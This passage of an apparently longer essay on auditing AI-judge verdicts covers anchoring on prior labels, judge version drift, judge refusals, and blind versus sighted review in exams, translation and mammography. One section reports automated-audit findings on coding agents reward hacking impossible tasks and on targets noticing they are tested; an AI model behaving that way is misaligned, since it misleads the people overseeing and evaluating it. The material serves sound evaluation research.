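Another experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues comes closer to an actual audit. People had classified 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged each message twice, once without a label and once with a wrong one. The wrong label was Llama's own for the 222 messages it had misclassified, and was chosen at random for the other 219.

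| GPT-4.1's verdict | No label shown | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| **222 messages first labelled incorrectly** | | |
| Correct label | 48 (21.62%) | 25 (11.26%) |
| Same wrong label | 146 (65.77%) | 181 (81.53%) |
| **219 messages first labelled correctly** | | |
| Correct label | 167 (76.26%) | 150 (68.49%) |
| The random wrong label | 25 (11.42%) | 41 (18.72%) |

Showing GPT-4.1 the old label nearly halved the number of corrections and created new errors. The model switched to the wrong label it was shown on 17 (10.18%) of the 167 messages in the second group that it had judged correctly when blind. A revision notice without a label caused no such problems, and the correction rate with it was 22.97%.

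In the "No label shown" column, GPT-4.1 repeated 146 of Llama's 222 mistakes without seeing them. Hiding the label produced 23 more corrections, which is few compared with the errors the two models shared. Again, blinding did not make the reviewer independent, even though the models came from different companies. Blind GPT-4.1 labeled 215 of the 441 messages correctly, against 219 for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. An auditor who replaced the old labels with the new ones would have introduced slightly more errors than they fixed.

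The table also suggests that real mistakes do more harm as labels than random errors. For Llama's real mistakes, agreement with the wrong label rose from 65.8% to 81.5%. In the copying model used above for examiners, that gives c = (0.815 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658) = 0.46. For the random wrong labels, agreement rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, so c is only 0.08. Real mistakes are usually plausible, so GPT-4.1 may have copied plausible errors and rejected implausible ones. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap, because the messages that Llama got wrong were probably harder, and an unsure judge may rely on any label it is given.

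### Warning the judge or deleting the label

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additional instructions in the judge's prompt. The first was to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score. The second was to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

Neither step-by-step reasoning nor the warning helped GPT-4.1 on the single summary used for this test. The metadata lowered the score it gave by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but having any prior score lowered the result as much as before.

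The warning did better on the 441 messages. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the second group was 74.43% whether or not a random wrong label was in view, and 7 of 163 correct verdicts flipped, instead of 17 of 167. With step-by-step reasoning, 20 of 149 flipped. The picture was more mixed for Llama's real mistakes:

| Corrections out of 222 | No label shown | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 48 | 25 |
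| Step-by-step reasoning | 82 | 50 |
| Warning | 66 | 50 |

Both additions made GPT-4.1 better at finding these errors, but seeing the old label still reduced its corrections by 16 with the warning and by 32 with step-by-step reasoning. The best figure in the table, 82, comes from step-by-step reasoning without the label. With that prompt, however, GPT-4.1 got only 149 of the other 219 messages right, down from 167.

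When possible, deleting the metadata is better than warning the judge about it, because a judge can't respond to a label that isn't there. A warning may work on one task and fail on another, so someone has to test it for each judge and task. Telling human annotators that their suggested tags came from an AI also made little difference.

### Explanations that change with the label

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) gives grounds to doubt that auditors can catch a biased judge by reading its reasons, as some hope to do. In the study, five small open models compared pairs of summaries and explained their choices. In most trials, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw the summaries with no labels, with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to older extraction software,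 with those labels swapped, or with a meaningless official-looking badge.

Swapping the labels often changed the explanation but not the verdict. In roughly 43% of these cases with Mistral-7B, and 25% to 35% with Llama-3.1-8B, the wording was closer to a description of the side the label favoured. For the other three judges, the share was 10% or less. The meaningless badge affected the two susceptible models about as much as the labels did.

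Tapwal and colleagues also report an average "drift" of 0.75 to 0.81 between the blind and labelled explanations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are doubtful because, by their formula, a drift of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which means the two explanations point in largely opposite directions. That would be very surprising for two explanations of the same choice. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which they also define.

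In another condition, the judges gave a verdict under swapped labels and then learned the true ones. Between 76% and 85% of verdicts changed, although the summaries had not. Asking the judges to work through a list of criteria barely helped (76% to 82%). What did help was a procedure in three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and gives no verdict.
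2. The notes become fixed, and the judge scores each summary from the notes alone.
3. The scores determine the ranking.

With this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed. Part of the improvement came from ties, because a judge that finds no difference between two texts is less likely to switch sides. When blind, judges that followed the procedure called 82% to 94% of the matched pairs a tie, which was the right answer for these pairs. The results have no confidence intervals, and no human checked the measure of explanations, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

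A convincing explanation from a sighted judge is weak evidence for an auditor, because the same judge might have written an equally convincing one under the opposite label.

### Context for automated auditors

Context other than labels can also change a result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the environment while a target model responds. Judge models then score the transcript from 1 to 10 for some unwanted behaviour. Petri creates new records instead of re-reading old ones, but as in a retrospective audit, someone must decide what the auditor should know beforehand.

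One of the behaviours was reward hacking, in which a coding agent uses an unintended workaround to "finish" an impossible task. Some auditors received nothing extra. Others received a real codebase for inspiration, and others again received transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, sorted by whether it had cheated. These are the average scores, from about 20 audits in each cell:

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Sorted transcripts |
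|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 can look almost innocent or thoroughly dishonest, depending on who audits it and what material they have. Giving auditors transcripts increased the reward hacking they found, but Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase by supplying only the benchmark's abstract. The auditors had apparently learned what sort of trap to build, rather than the targets' weaknesses. With a differently worded description of reward hacking, the transcripts made no difference. Neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

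If a team describes an earlier finding to an automated auditor and the auditor then finds the same thing, the team has not replicated the finding blind. It may have found a more effective test, which is useful, but its score is not comparable to the earlier one.

Scoring instructions also affect the results. Slater and colleagues had the same three judges grade the audits of the differently worded scenarios twice. On a scale of 1 to 10, the codebase clearly lowered reward hacking in three of the four pairs. With another team's yes-or-no rubric, the difference was in the same direction but not significant, probably because yes-or-no answers hide small differences. The number of questions in a prompt can also affect accuracy. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 Petri transcripts by hand for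 signs that the target knew it was being tested. A judge that scored one quality per call matched their labels better than one that scored every quality at once.

### When a new version replaces the judge

Two competent judge models can differ in strictness. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental-health conversations, three judge models ranked 20 AI systems in nearly the same order, but one scored 0.077 above the overall average of 0.524 and another scored 0.045 below it. If a team graded outputs with the more lenient of these two judges and later re-graded them with the stricter one, scores could fall by about 0.12 even if nothing was wrong with the original scores.

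Two judges can agree on most responses and still produce different refusal rates. In *PowerBench*, the benchmark's own judge and an independent one disagreed on only 151 of 2,880 responses (5.2%), but in 133 of those cases only the benchmark's judge labeled the response a refusal. Because most of the disagreements went in the same direction, the two refusal rates differ by 4 percentage points.

Often nobody decides to use a stricter judge. The provider releases a new version, and the team updates. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what an update does to the scores. They describe a judge with a simple model:

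score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of an item on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight of each criterion, b for general leniency, and g for the step that converts the result to a score on the scale. If only b changes, every item's score moves in the same direction and the ranking stays the same. If w changes, some items overtake others, and no conversion table can correct this, because two items with the same old score may need different new ones. If g becomes flat, the judge gives nearly every item the same score, and a conversion table can't recover the differences between them.

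Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open models on 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions with known reviewer scores and flaws. They used 48 proposals as anchors, a fixed reference set that included 12 clean and 12 flawed proposals, and the other 300 as the pool. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

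| Update | Average shift on the pool (standard deviations) | Kendall's tau, old against new | Turnover in the top 30% | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Newer judges can be more lenient than older ones. Qwen, for example, became more lenient on both the anchors and the pool. Zhang and Yang treat this change mainly as a shift in leniency.

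Gemma's average shift is small enough to be chance, but it is misleading because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. A team that checked only the average would have concluded that the update was harmless.

Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although its answers had the right format and its comments were specific to each proposal. When it listed defects without giving a score, it separated clean proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor had, so only the step from comments to a score had failed. Rewording the instructions partly restored the spread of scores, and the same version still distinguished good from bad on code reviews. A spot check of the comments would have missed the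 problem, so auditors should also check the distribution of scores.

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, because judge models don't always give the same answer twice. Zhang and Yang scored the pool a second time with the same versions and found that the update itself had added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. On these figures, most of Mistral's 59% turnover would have occurred without any update, because the old version's rankings were already unreliable.

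A change in scores can be an improvement. The new versions of Qwen and Gemma separated the clean anchors from the flawed ones far more sharply than the old versions did. An auditor might well prefer the new judge's verdicts but still be unable to compare them with the old ones.

### A check with about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose that a team score a set of anchors from its own field, at a cost of about 200 calls, before it lets a new judge score anything important. The team then asks these questions in order:

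| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge still tell items apart? | More than half of its scores are the same, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | Old and new rankings agree less than either version agrees with itself | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the level moved? | More than 10% of anchors land on the other side of the pass mark | Calibrate: fit a conversion from old scores to new |

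The order matters because calibration is easy and tempting, but it repairs only the last of these faults. It can correct the average score while leaving individual scores wrong. On the pool, the best straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the item-by-item variation in the gap between old and new scores, even for Qwen.

With the thresholds already fixed, Zhang and Yang tried the check on GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the anchors and still separated good from bad, but 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, which led to a recommendation to calibrate. When they rescored the pool, the shift was larger, at 0.73 standard deviations, and 33% of the proposals crossed the pass mark. Calibration reduced this to 19%. An auditor who had used GPT-5.5 to check GPT-5.4's verdicts without any anchors might have reported an error rate of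 33%, although much of that came from a change in strictness. A switch between two DeepSeek models also led to a recommendation to calibrate, but that recommendation has not been tested on the pool.

The check is a sensible proposal, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhang and Yang settled the thresholds after they had seen much of the data, and three updates are too few to show how common each fault is. The second question may also be too strict. For all three families, old and new rankings on the pool agreed less with each other than either version agreed with itself, so taking the question literally would require rescoring even for Qwen. The anchors can also mislead in either direction, as they overstated Gemma's average shift and understated GPT-5.5's.

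### Missing verdicts

A judge model's refusal to score a record can go unnoticed when scores are averaged, whereas a human reviewer who refuses usually tells somebody. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, used Claude to score answers to six safety questions, among others. Claude refused to score two of the six, whatever the answer was. The software averaged the other four, and nothing in the original report showed that two questions were missing for every model. The researchers now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals separately.

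The opposite mistake is to record the judge's failure as the system's. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which measures how often models refuse questions about biological research, one judge marked 58.1% of responses as "non-responsive". Two other judges used that label for 17.3% and 10.5% of the same responses. The researchers read the affected responses and found long technical answers, which the judge had labeled "non-responsive" because it failed to classify them.

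Missing verdicts matter more when they are not random. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how language-model judges respond to reworded prompts, one judge declined to give a verdict on a quarter of the relevance items, while another declined none of the same prompts. The researchers warn that these gaps are not random and are a serious problem for anyone who judges medical or otherwise sensitive material.

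Filters on current models are likely to leave gaps in their reviews, especially in medicine, biology and chemistry. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) asked models to predict scientific results. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of the 100 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69. All of these refusals came from the provider's filter for biological risk. Both models refused all the medicine tasks and most of those in biology and chemistry, but few in materials science. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge reading the same material could easily trigger the same filter, and an audit of dangerous outputs would then lose the records it was set up to examine.

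Suppose a judge reads 1,000 transcripts, declines to assess 100 and calls 45 of the other 900 harmful. Excluding the declined transcripts gives a harm rate of 5%. If the judge's verdicts are taken as correct, the rate across all 1,000 is 4.5% if none of the declined transcripts is harmful and 14.5% if all of them are. The gap between these limits always equals the share of transcripts declined, so adding more transcripts narrows it only if the judge declines a smaller share of them. When refusals cluster on hazardous topics, the true rate may well be above 5%.

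Ahlqvist and colleagues handled refusals differently. If a judge refused a scenario under one method, they dropped it for every method in the comparison. In one comparison of 50 scenarios, this left between 42 and 45 for the measures that relied on the judge. This is a fair way to compare methods because all of them are tested on the same scenarios. It doesn't correct an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs, since the dropped scenarios may be the worst ones, and it could hide a difference between methods that appears only in those scenarios.

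Repeating a call can recover some missing judgments. In the yes-or-no grading by Slater and colleagues, 20 of 720 judgments came back without a readable answer, and repeating the calls recovered 19 of them. But refusals recurred when researchers repeated the questions in *HealthBench-Psych*, where two Claude models being tested had refused 13 conversations between them. A team should therefore log malformed answers and refusals separately, because repeating the call is likely to fix only the malformed answers.

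Rewording the prompt until the judge complies is risky. *JudgeSense* points out that a rewording can decide whether a judge answers at all, so the set of answered items may change with the wording. The verdicts may change too, as they did for Mistral 3.2. Another option is to change the judge. Slater and colleagues switched from Claude Sonnet 5 to a panel of three open models after too many refusals. If an audit uses a substitute only for the declined records, the substitute should also grade a sample of the records that the first judge graded, so that a difference in strictness isn't mistaken for a difference between topics. If the declined records are few and hazardous, it is probably better to have qualified people grade them.

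## When is it better to leave earlier labels visible?

Hiding earlier labels can also hide what the first reviewer noticed. In a long agent transcript, a first grader's comment might point to the one tool call that explains a failure, which a blind reviewer may miss. In one large examination experiment, the loss of this kind of information appears to have outweighed the benefit of blinding.

### Four ways to re-mark an examination

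The experiment is Ofqual's own, from 2015. Thirty-two senior examiners re-marked 280 scripts from three examination papers. All the scripts had already gone through an official challenge to their marks the year before. Ofqual compared four procedures:

- In a sighted review, the examiner saw the original marks and notes, and changed a mark only if it could not be justified.
- In a sighted review with a tolerance, the examiner did the same, but the original total stood unless the new one differed by more than two marks (or three, in a second version).
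- In a single blind re-mark, one examiner marked a clean copy.
- In a double blind re-mark, two examiners marked clean copies separately and then settled their differences by telephone.

Marks were judged by their distance from each script's "true score", the mark it would get if examiners made no random errors. Of the original marks, 74% were within two marks of the estimated true score. The double blind re-mark did best, at 86%. Ordinary sighted review was some 5 or 6 percentage points lower, and the single blind re-mark was lower still. On the paper with mostly long answers, the single blind re-mark did worst of the four sets of marks.

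Nobody knows a script's true score, so Ofqual estimated it by averaging all the single blind marks for that script. The design implies about 8 to 12 of them per script. This favours both blind procedures, because Ofqual compared each blind mark with an average that included it. If there are ten blind marks and all examiners are equally accurate, an outside mark will typically be about 10% further from the average than one of the ten. The mean of two outside marks will typically be about 22% further from it than the mean of two of the ten.

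The estimate has another bias in the same direction. On the long-answer paper, sighted examiners raised the original marks by an average of 0.85, while blind examiners left the average almost unchanged (+0.01). If the sighted examiners were right to be more generous, comparing their marks with the estimated true score treats their accuracy as error.

So the single blind re-mark did worse than sighted review despite starting with an advantage, which makes the case for sighted review stronger than Ofqual's ranking suggests. The double blind re-mark's narrow lead is also less reliable than it looks. If errors follow a bell curve and discussion works like averaging, its result would fall from 86% to about 77% without the 22% advantage, below the sighted result. Both assumptions are crude, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on a lead of 5 or 6 points.

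The order of the reviews could have had the opposite effect. Examiners did their sighted reviews before their blind ones, and some scripts appeared in both. Ofqual thought they were unlikely to remember the original marks because there were so many scripts. If they did remember some, the supposedly blind marks, and the true scores calculated from them, would have moved towards the originals.

Ofqual asked the pairs of examiners why their marks had differed. The cause they most often said occurred at least sometimes was that one of them had overlooked something creditworthy. This can make a single blind re-mark go wrong, and an examiner who can see the original ticks has some protection against it. Of the 31 examiners who answered a questionnaire, 14 preferred sighted review, nearly as many preferred a double blind re-mark, and none chose a single blind one.

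Examiners who could see the earlier marks also found gross errors. On one paper, the largest increase was 44 or 45 marks under every procedure, presumably for the same script. Examiners evidently don't copy an earlier total when it is absurd.

Sighted review may owe some of its success to examiners who work partly blind. Several examiners said they normally re-mark the whole script, almost as if it had no marks on it, and only then compare their mark with the original. Others said they mainly looked to confirm the original mark. Ofqual's results combine both groups, so we can't tell whether the first group did better.

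A tolerance rule, which overturns an old score only if the new one is very different, can discard real corrections. AI audit teams may be tempted to use one too, on the theory that small differences are matters of taste. On one of Ofqual's papers, a three-mark tolerance raised the share of unchanged marks from 20% to 87%, but it left marks further from the estimated true score than a two-mark tolerance did. Many of the small changes it discarded were apparently real corrections, though others were matters of taste.

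### Editing somebody else's list of errors

Oversights matter even more when the task is to list every error in a text. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, studied this with professional translators at Google. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an annotator judges a translation by highlighting each error and giving it a category and a severity. In re-annotation, an annotator starts with somebody's existing highlights and can delete, change or add to them.

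The highlights came from the annotator's own earlier work, from another translator or from one of two automatic systems, and nobody told the annotators which. These are their edits as percentages of the number of errors already marked, with Chinese–English first and English–German second:

| | Own work | Another translator's | Automatic system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81 / 83 | 62 / 67 | 48 / 48 |
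| Changed | 8 / 6 | 13 / 12 | 23 / 28 |
| Deleted | 11 / 10 | 25 / 21 | 29 / 25 |
| New errors added | 30 / 41 | 59 / 55 | 174 / 202 |

The bottom row is the best evidence for sighted review in this study. Annotators added far more error highlights than they removed, even when revising their own work. They also kept most of their own highlights but fewer than half of the automatic ones.

Riley and colleagues planted false errors in one document for each language pair to see how far the annotators would trust bad labels. They highlighted one or two words that none of three translators had marked, and labelled them as major errors of a random type. They expected annotators to keep almost none of these. On average, annotators kept 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few annotators raised these averages considerably. The medians were 8.8% and 13.5%, and one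 English–German annotator kept 78.8%.

A random error label on a correct word is about the easiest false error to reject. When GPT-4.1 served as a judge, it copied another model's real mistakes much more readily than random ones, and translators may well do the same. So the planted errors probably give a low estimate of how many plausible false errors reviewers keep when they can see the earlier labels.

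### Whether more agreement means better labels

Riley and colleagues had no correct list of errors to compare with, so they used agreement between annotators as their evidence of quality. For each document, one translator revised her own highlights, while two others revised each other's. Riley and colleagues then compared the first translator with each of the other two. She and the pair had never seen each other's work, so they could not have agreed because of copying, which would have made the evidence circular.

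Revised annotations still agreed with each other more than unrevised ones did. The overlap in highlighted text, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.306 to 0.359 in Chinese–English and from 0.324 to 0.394 in English–German. Agreement about which of two translations was better rose from 0.526 to 0.566 in Chinese–English and from 0.572 to 0.659 in English–German. Each comparison uses the first translator and the same member of the pair.

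Part of the rise in overlap could come simply from people highlighting more text. Two people who each highlight 6% of a text at random have an expected overlap score of 0.06, and at 8% it is 0.08. When translators revised a colleague's work, the number of marked errors grew by about a third, so they would have agreed somewhat more even if the new highlights had been random. The rise in agreement on whole translations is better evidence because this problem affects it less.

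A more serious problem is that the study doesn't compare revision with annotating the same texts a second time from a blank page. Every translator had already annotated the same translations from scratch before revising anything, so the improvement may have come from seeing a colleague's highlights or from returning to a familiar text with more time. The 30% to 41% of new errors that translators marked when revising their own annotations suggests that a second look helps a lot by itself.

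Even without these problems, agreement between separate groups could only show that the groups make fewer random errors. If an auditor planted the same false errors in both groups' material, any that the groups failed to remove would raise agreement and lower accuracy. Pre-filled labels from a single judge model could have the same effect.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators who divided up videos with pre-filled labels agreed with each other more than unassisted annotators did (0.67 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect), but the two groups were about equally accurate when measured against a consensus. The researchers take this as reassurance that the labels did not distort anyone's judgment. However, the consensus combined the work of all six annotators of each video, so a shift shared by the assisted annotators would have moved the consensus too.

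### Mammograms read twice

Breast screening offers a better test, because a cancer is usually discovered eventually, whatever the readers agreed on. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram, and the second may or may not see the first reader's assessment.

A Dutch programme alternated between the two methods each month for two years, covering 87,487 mammograms. It recalled a woman for further tests if either radiologist asked, and two years of follow-up showed which cancers both had missed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) discusses the programme's results alongside its own.

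| | Second reader blind | Second reader sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 83% | 76% |

Blind reading missed fewer cancers than sighted reading but sent more healthy women for tests. The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, although the difference in cancers found per 1,000 women is not. The region replaced sighted reading with blind reading in 2015, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*.

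The largest change was in how often the readers disagreed. Under blind reading, 57% of recalls came from only one of the two radiologists, compared with 29% under sighted reading. Some of this drop may mean little, because a second reader who saw that a colleague had already asked for a recall had no practical reason to object if the woman would be recalled anyway. But sensitivity also fell, which would not have happened if sighted readers had only stopped recording pointless objections.

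The Dutch rule treats every disagreement as a positive result, which favors blind reading. In a later analysis, a third radiologist reviewed the disputed mammograms and decided which women to recall. This would have cut the sensitivity of blind reading from 83% to 76%, and sighted reading from 76% to 73%. Blind reading with a third radiologist would therefore have found the same share of cancers as sighted reading without one, while recalling 2.2% of women instead of 2.8%. The third radiologist's decisions did not affect patients' care, which may have influenced the result.

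Cooper and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres, where a third reader or a group settled all disagreements. Sensitivity was almost identical, at 82.4% when the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision and 82.6% when the second reader could see it. Blind reading had a small advantage in the share of recalled women who had cancer, at 22.1% against 20.6%.

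The English readers were also less influenced by the first reader's decision than the Dutch readers appear to have been, and only when that decision was to recall the woman. In those cases, a blind second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time and a sighted one 33.0%, which is a copying rate of only about 0.15 in the model used earlier for examiners. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no detectable difference. In an audit, this would mean that sighted reviewers let some false accusations stand but were as likely as blind reviewers to notice a failure that the first grader had missed.

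These English figures are observational. Most centres used one method throughout, and the centres may have differed in other ways. First readers always decide before there is another reader's decision to see, yet they also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blind. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding, but they acknowledge that some of its apparent advantage may be due to other characteristics of the centres that chose it.

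The two programmes together suggest that the value of a blind review depends heavily on how auditors handle disagreements between reviewers. Auditors will raise too many false alarms if they treat every disagreement as an error, but if they discard the disagreements, they will lose the failures that only the second reviewer caught.

### Trading bias against noise

A little algebra explains how sighted review can give better scores and still make a poor audit. Suppose that a record has a true score T. The prior score is T + b + e₁, where b is a consistent bias, such as the leniency of an old grader, and e₁ is random error. A blind reviewer would give T + e₂. The two random errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance σ². A sighted reviewer gives weight w to the prior score and 1 − w to the score they would have given blind:

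final score = w(T + b + e₁) + (1 − w)(T + e₂)

Subtracting T leaves an error of wb + we₁ + (1 − w)e₂. Squaring it and taking the average removes the cross terms, because the random errors are independent and average zero:

mean squared error = (w² + (1 − w)²)σ² + w²b²

The first term is noise, which is smallest when w is one half, because averaging two scores cancels some of their random error. The second is the bias that the reviewer has taken over. A single blind score has a mean squared error of σ², so sighted review is more accurate whenever:

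b² < 2σ²(1 − w)/w

At w = 0.5, the condition is that b² is less than 2σ², or that the bias is less than about 1.4 times the typical random error. At w = 2/3, the bias must be smaller than the typical random error itself. If random errors have a standard deviation of three marks, the typical errors (root mean squares) are:

| Bias of the prior score | One blind score | Sighted, w = 0.5 | Sighted, w = 2/3 | Average of two blind scores |
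|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 marks | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 marks | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 marks | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 marks | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

When the bias is small, the procedures rank in the table as they did for Ofqual, with two blind scores best, then one sighted score, then one blind score. This order is expected for examination marks because the original examiners had the same training and mark scheme as the re-markers. An old judge model doesn't share that background with the auditors reviewing its labels.

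These weights are realistic. In the model, seeing the prior score multiplies the average gap between the two marks by 1 − w. The gaps in Murphy's experiment imply a w of 0.50, and those for Vidal Rodeiro's Greek scripts imply 0.66.

Pathologists did something similar with estimates from an AI system. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 of them to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the system's estimate in view. The system's estimate had nearly as much influence on their final answer as their own earlier one, and more when they were short of time. Their estimates became more accurate on average. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, a pathologist whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important threshold followed the system's wrong estimate to the other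 side. The results show both terms of the formula, with less noise overall but some errors that the pathologists had not made by themselves.

In the extreme case, a reviewer may accept the earlier judgment completely. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) models a person who takes an algorithm's ranking as the truth before choosing from the items it offers. It proves that the pair is then always less accurate than the algorithm alone, because the person contributes no independent knowledge but can still make new mistakes.

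The condition for sighted review is stricter if the two reviewers tend to make the same random mistakes. If their errors have correlation ρ and w = 0.5, the bias must satisfy b² < 2(1 − ρ)σ². At a correlation of 0.5, the limit on b² is half what it is when the errors are uncorrelated. The stricter limit is relevant to judge models, which often make the same errors even when they can't see each other's labels.

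In principle, a prior score is always worth having. The weight that minimises the error is:

w = σ²/(2σ² + b²)

The best weight to give the prior score is never zero. Even if that score has a bias of six marks and both scores have random errors of three, a reviewer who gave it a weight of one sixth would have a typical error of 2.7 marks, slightly better than the 3.0 for a blind score. But nobody can choose this weight without knowing the bias, which is often what the audit is meant to find out.

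Showing reviewers the earlier scores also makes an audit underestimate the earlier grader's bias, b. On average, a blind score differs from the earlier score by the full b, but a sighted score differs by only (1 − w)b, where w is the weight reviewers give the earlier score. Suppose the earlier grader is two marks too generous and w is one half. The sighted scores are more accurate than single blind scores (2.3 against 3.0 in the table), but they average only one mark below the grader's, so the audit would report half of the actual leniency.

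Averaging over many records mostly cancels the noise that made single blind scores unreliable, but it does not reduce the bias that sighted reviewers take over from the prior scores. In a blind review of 200 records with the same random errors, the standard error of the average difference is only 0.3 marks. Noise mattered a great deal to Ofqual because it was asking what mark to give one candidate. It matters much less to an auditor who wants to know whether a grader was lenient across 200 transcripts.

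### Judging first and looking afterwards

Auditors can keep the advantages of both methods by using blind-first review, in which reviewers record a blind verdict, then see the earlier label and may give a second verdict. The first verdict has to stay on file unchanged.

It yields three numbers for each record where an ordinary sighted review yields two. Suppose that the prior score is 16, the blind score 12 and the final score 15. The blind score shows a disagreement of four marks, which a sighted review might have reduced to one or two without leaving a trace. The final score can make use of anything the first grader noticed. The three together also show how far this reviewer moved towards the label:

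w = (final score − blind score)/(prior score − blind score) = (15 − 12)/(16 − 12) = 0.75

Researchers call this measure the weight of advice, and Rosbach and colleagues use a version of it. It is undefined when the blind and prior scores are equal, and a single record is little evidence of how a reviewer behaves. Across a hundred records, it can distinguish a reviewer who changes scores only when the first grader had a good reason from one who nearly always defers. The translator who kept 78.8% of the planted errors would probably stand out.

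With pass or fail labels, the useful cases are the ones where the reviewer switches to the earlier label. A reviewer who switches because the earlier comment pointed to a tool call they had missed has corrected an oversight. If they can't name anything they missed, they have probably deferred to the earlier label. If the reviewer had seen that label from the start, the audit would have recorded both cases as agreement.

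Ofqual's double blind re-mark used this kind of procedure. The examiners marked separately, received a file showing where their marks differed, and then discussed the differences. They saw another blind mark rather than the original one, but only after marking the script themselves. No examiner described reaching agreement as generally difficult. The discussion took roughly six minutes per script, on top of marking it twice.

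The main objection to hiding earlier labels is that people who have committed to a verdict may not reconsider it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 abnormalities were present in each. Eleven saw an AI system's verdicts from the start. The other eight gave a provisional answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's verdicts.

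| | AI verdicts shown from the start | AI verdicts shown afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among radiologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*Only findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to agree.

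The radiologists who answered first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. That was about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were (94%). The low number of revisions is harder to dismiss than the differences in accuracy between the groups, which are small and could be due to chance. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here because someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%.

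This stubbornness is a drawback in a clinic, where only the final answer affects the dog's care. It matters less in an audit, because the blind verdicts and the prior labels are both on file, and the organisers can send disagreements to an adjudicator or, for numerical scores, combine the two themselves. Answering first didn't appear to take longer, though times varied so much between radiologists that a modest delay could have gone unnoticed.

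Showing the earlier label from the start is defensible when there is money for only one reading and the purpose is to settle an individual case, such as a developer's appeal against a score. Ofqual's results support this, provided that the original grader was reasonably unbiased. If reviewers instead answer before seeing the label, the organisers should plan to resolve disagreements themselves, because reviewers like Fogliato's radiologists will leave nearly all of them unresolved.

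## How are records stripped of labels and reviewed?

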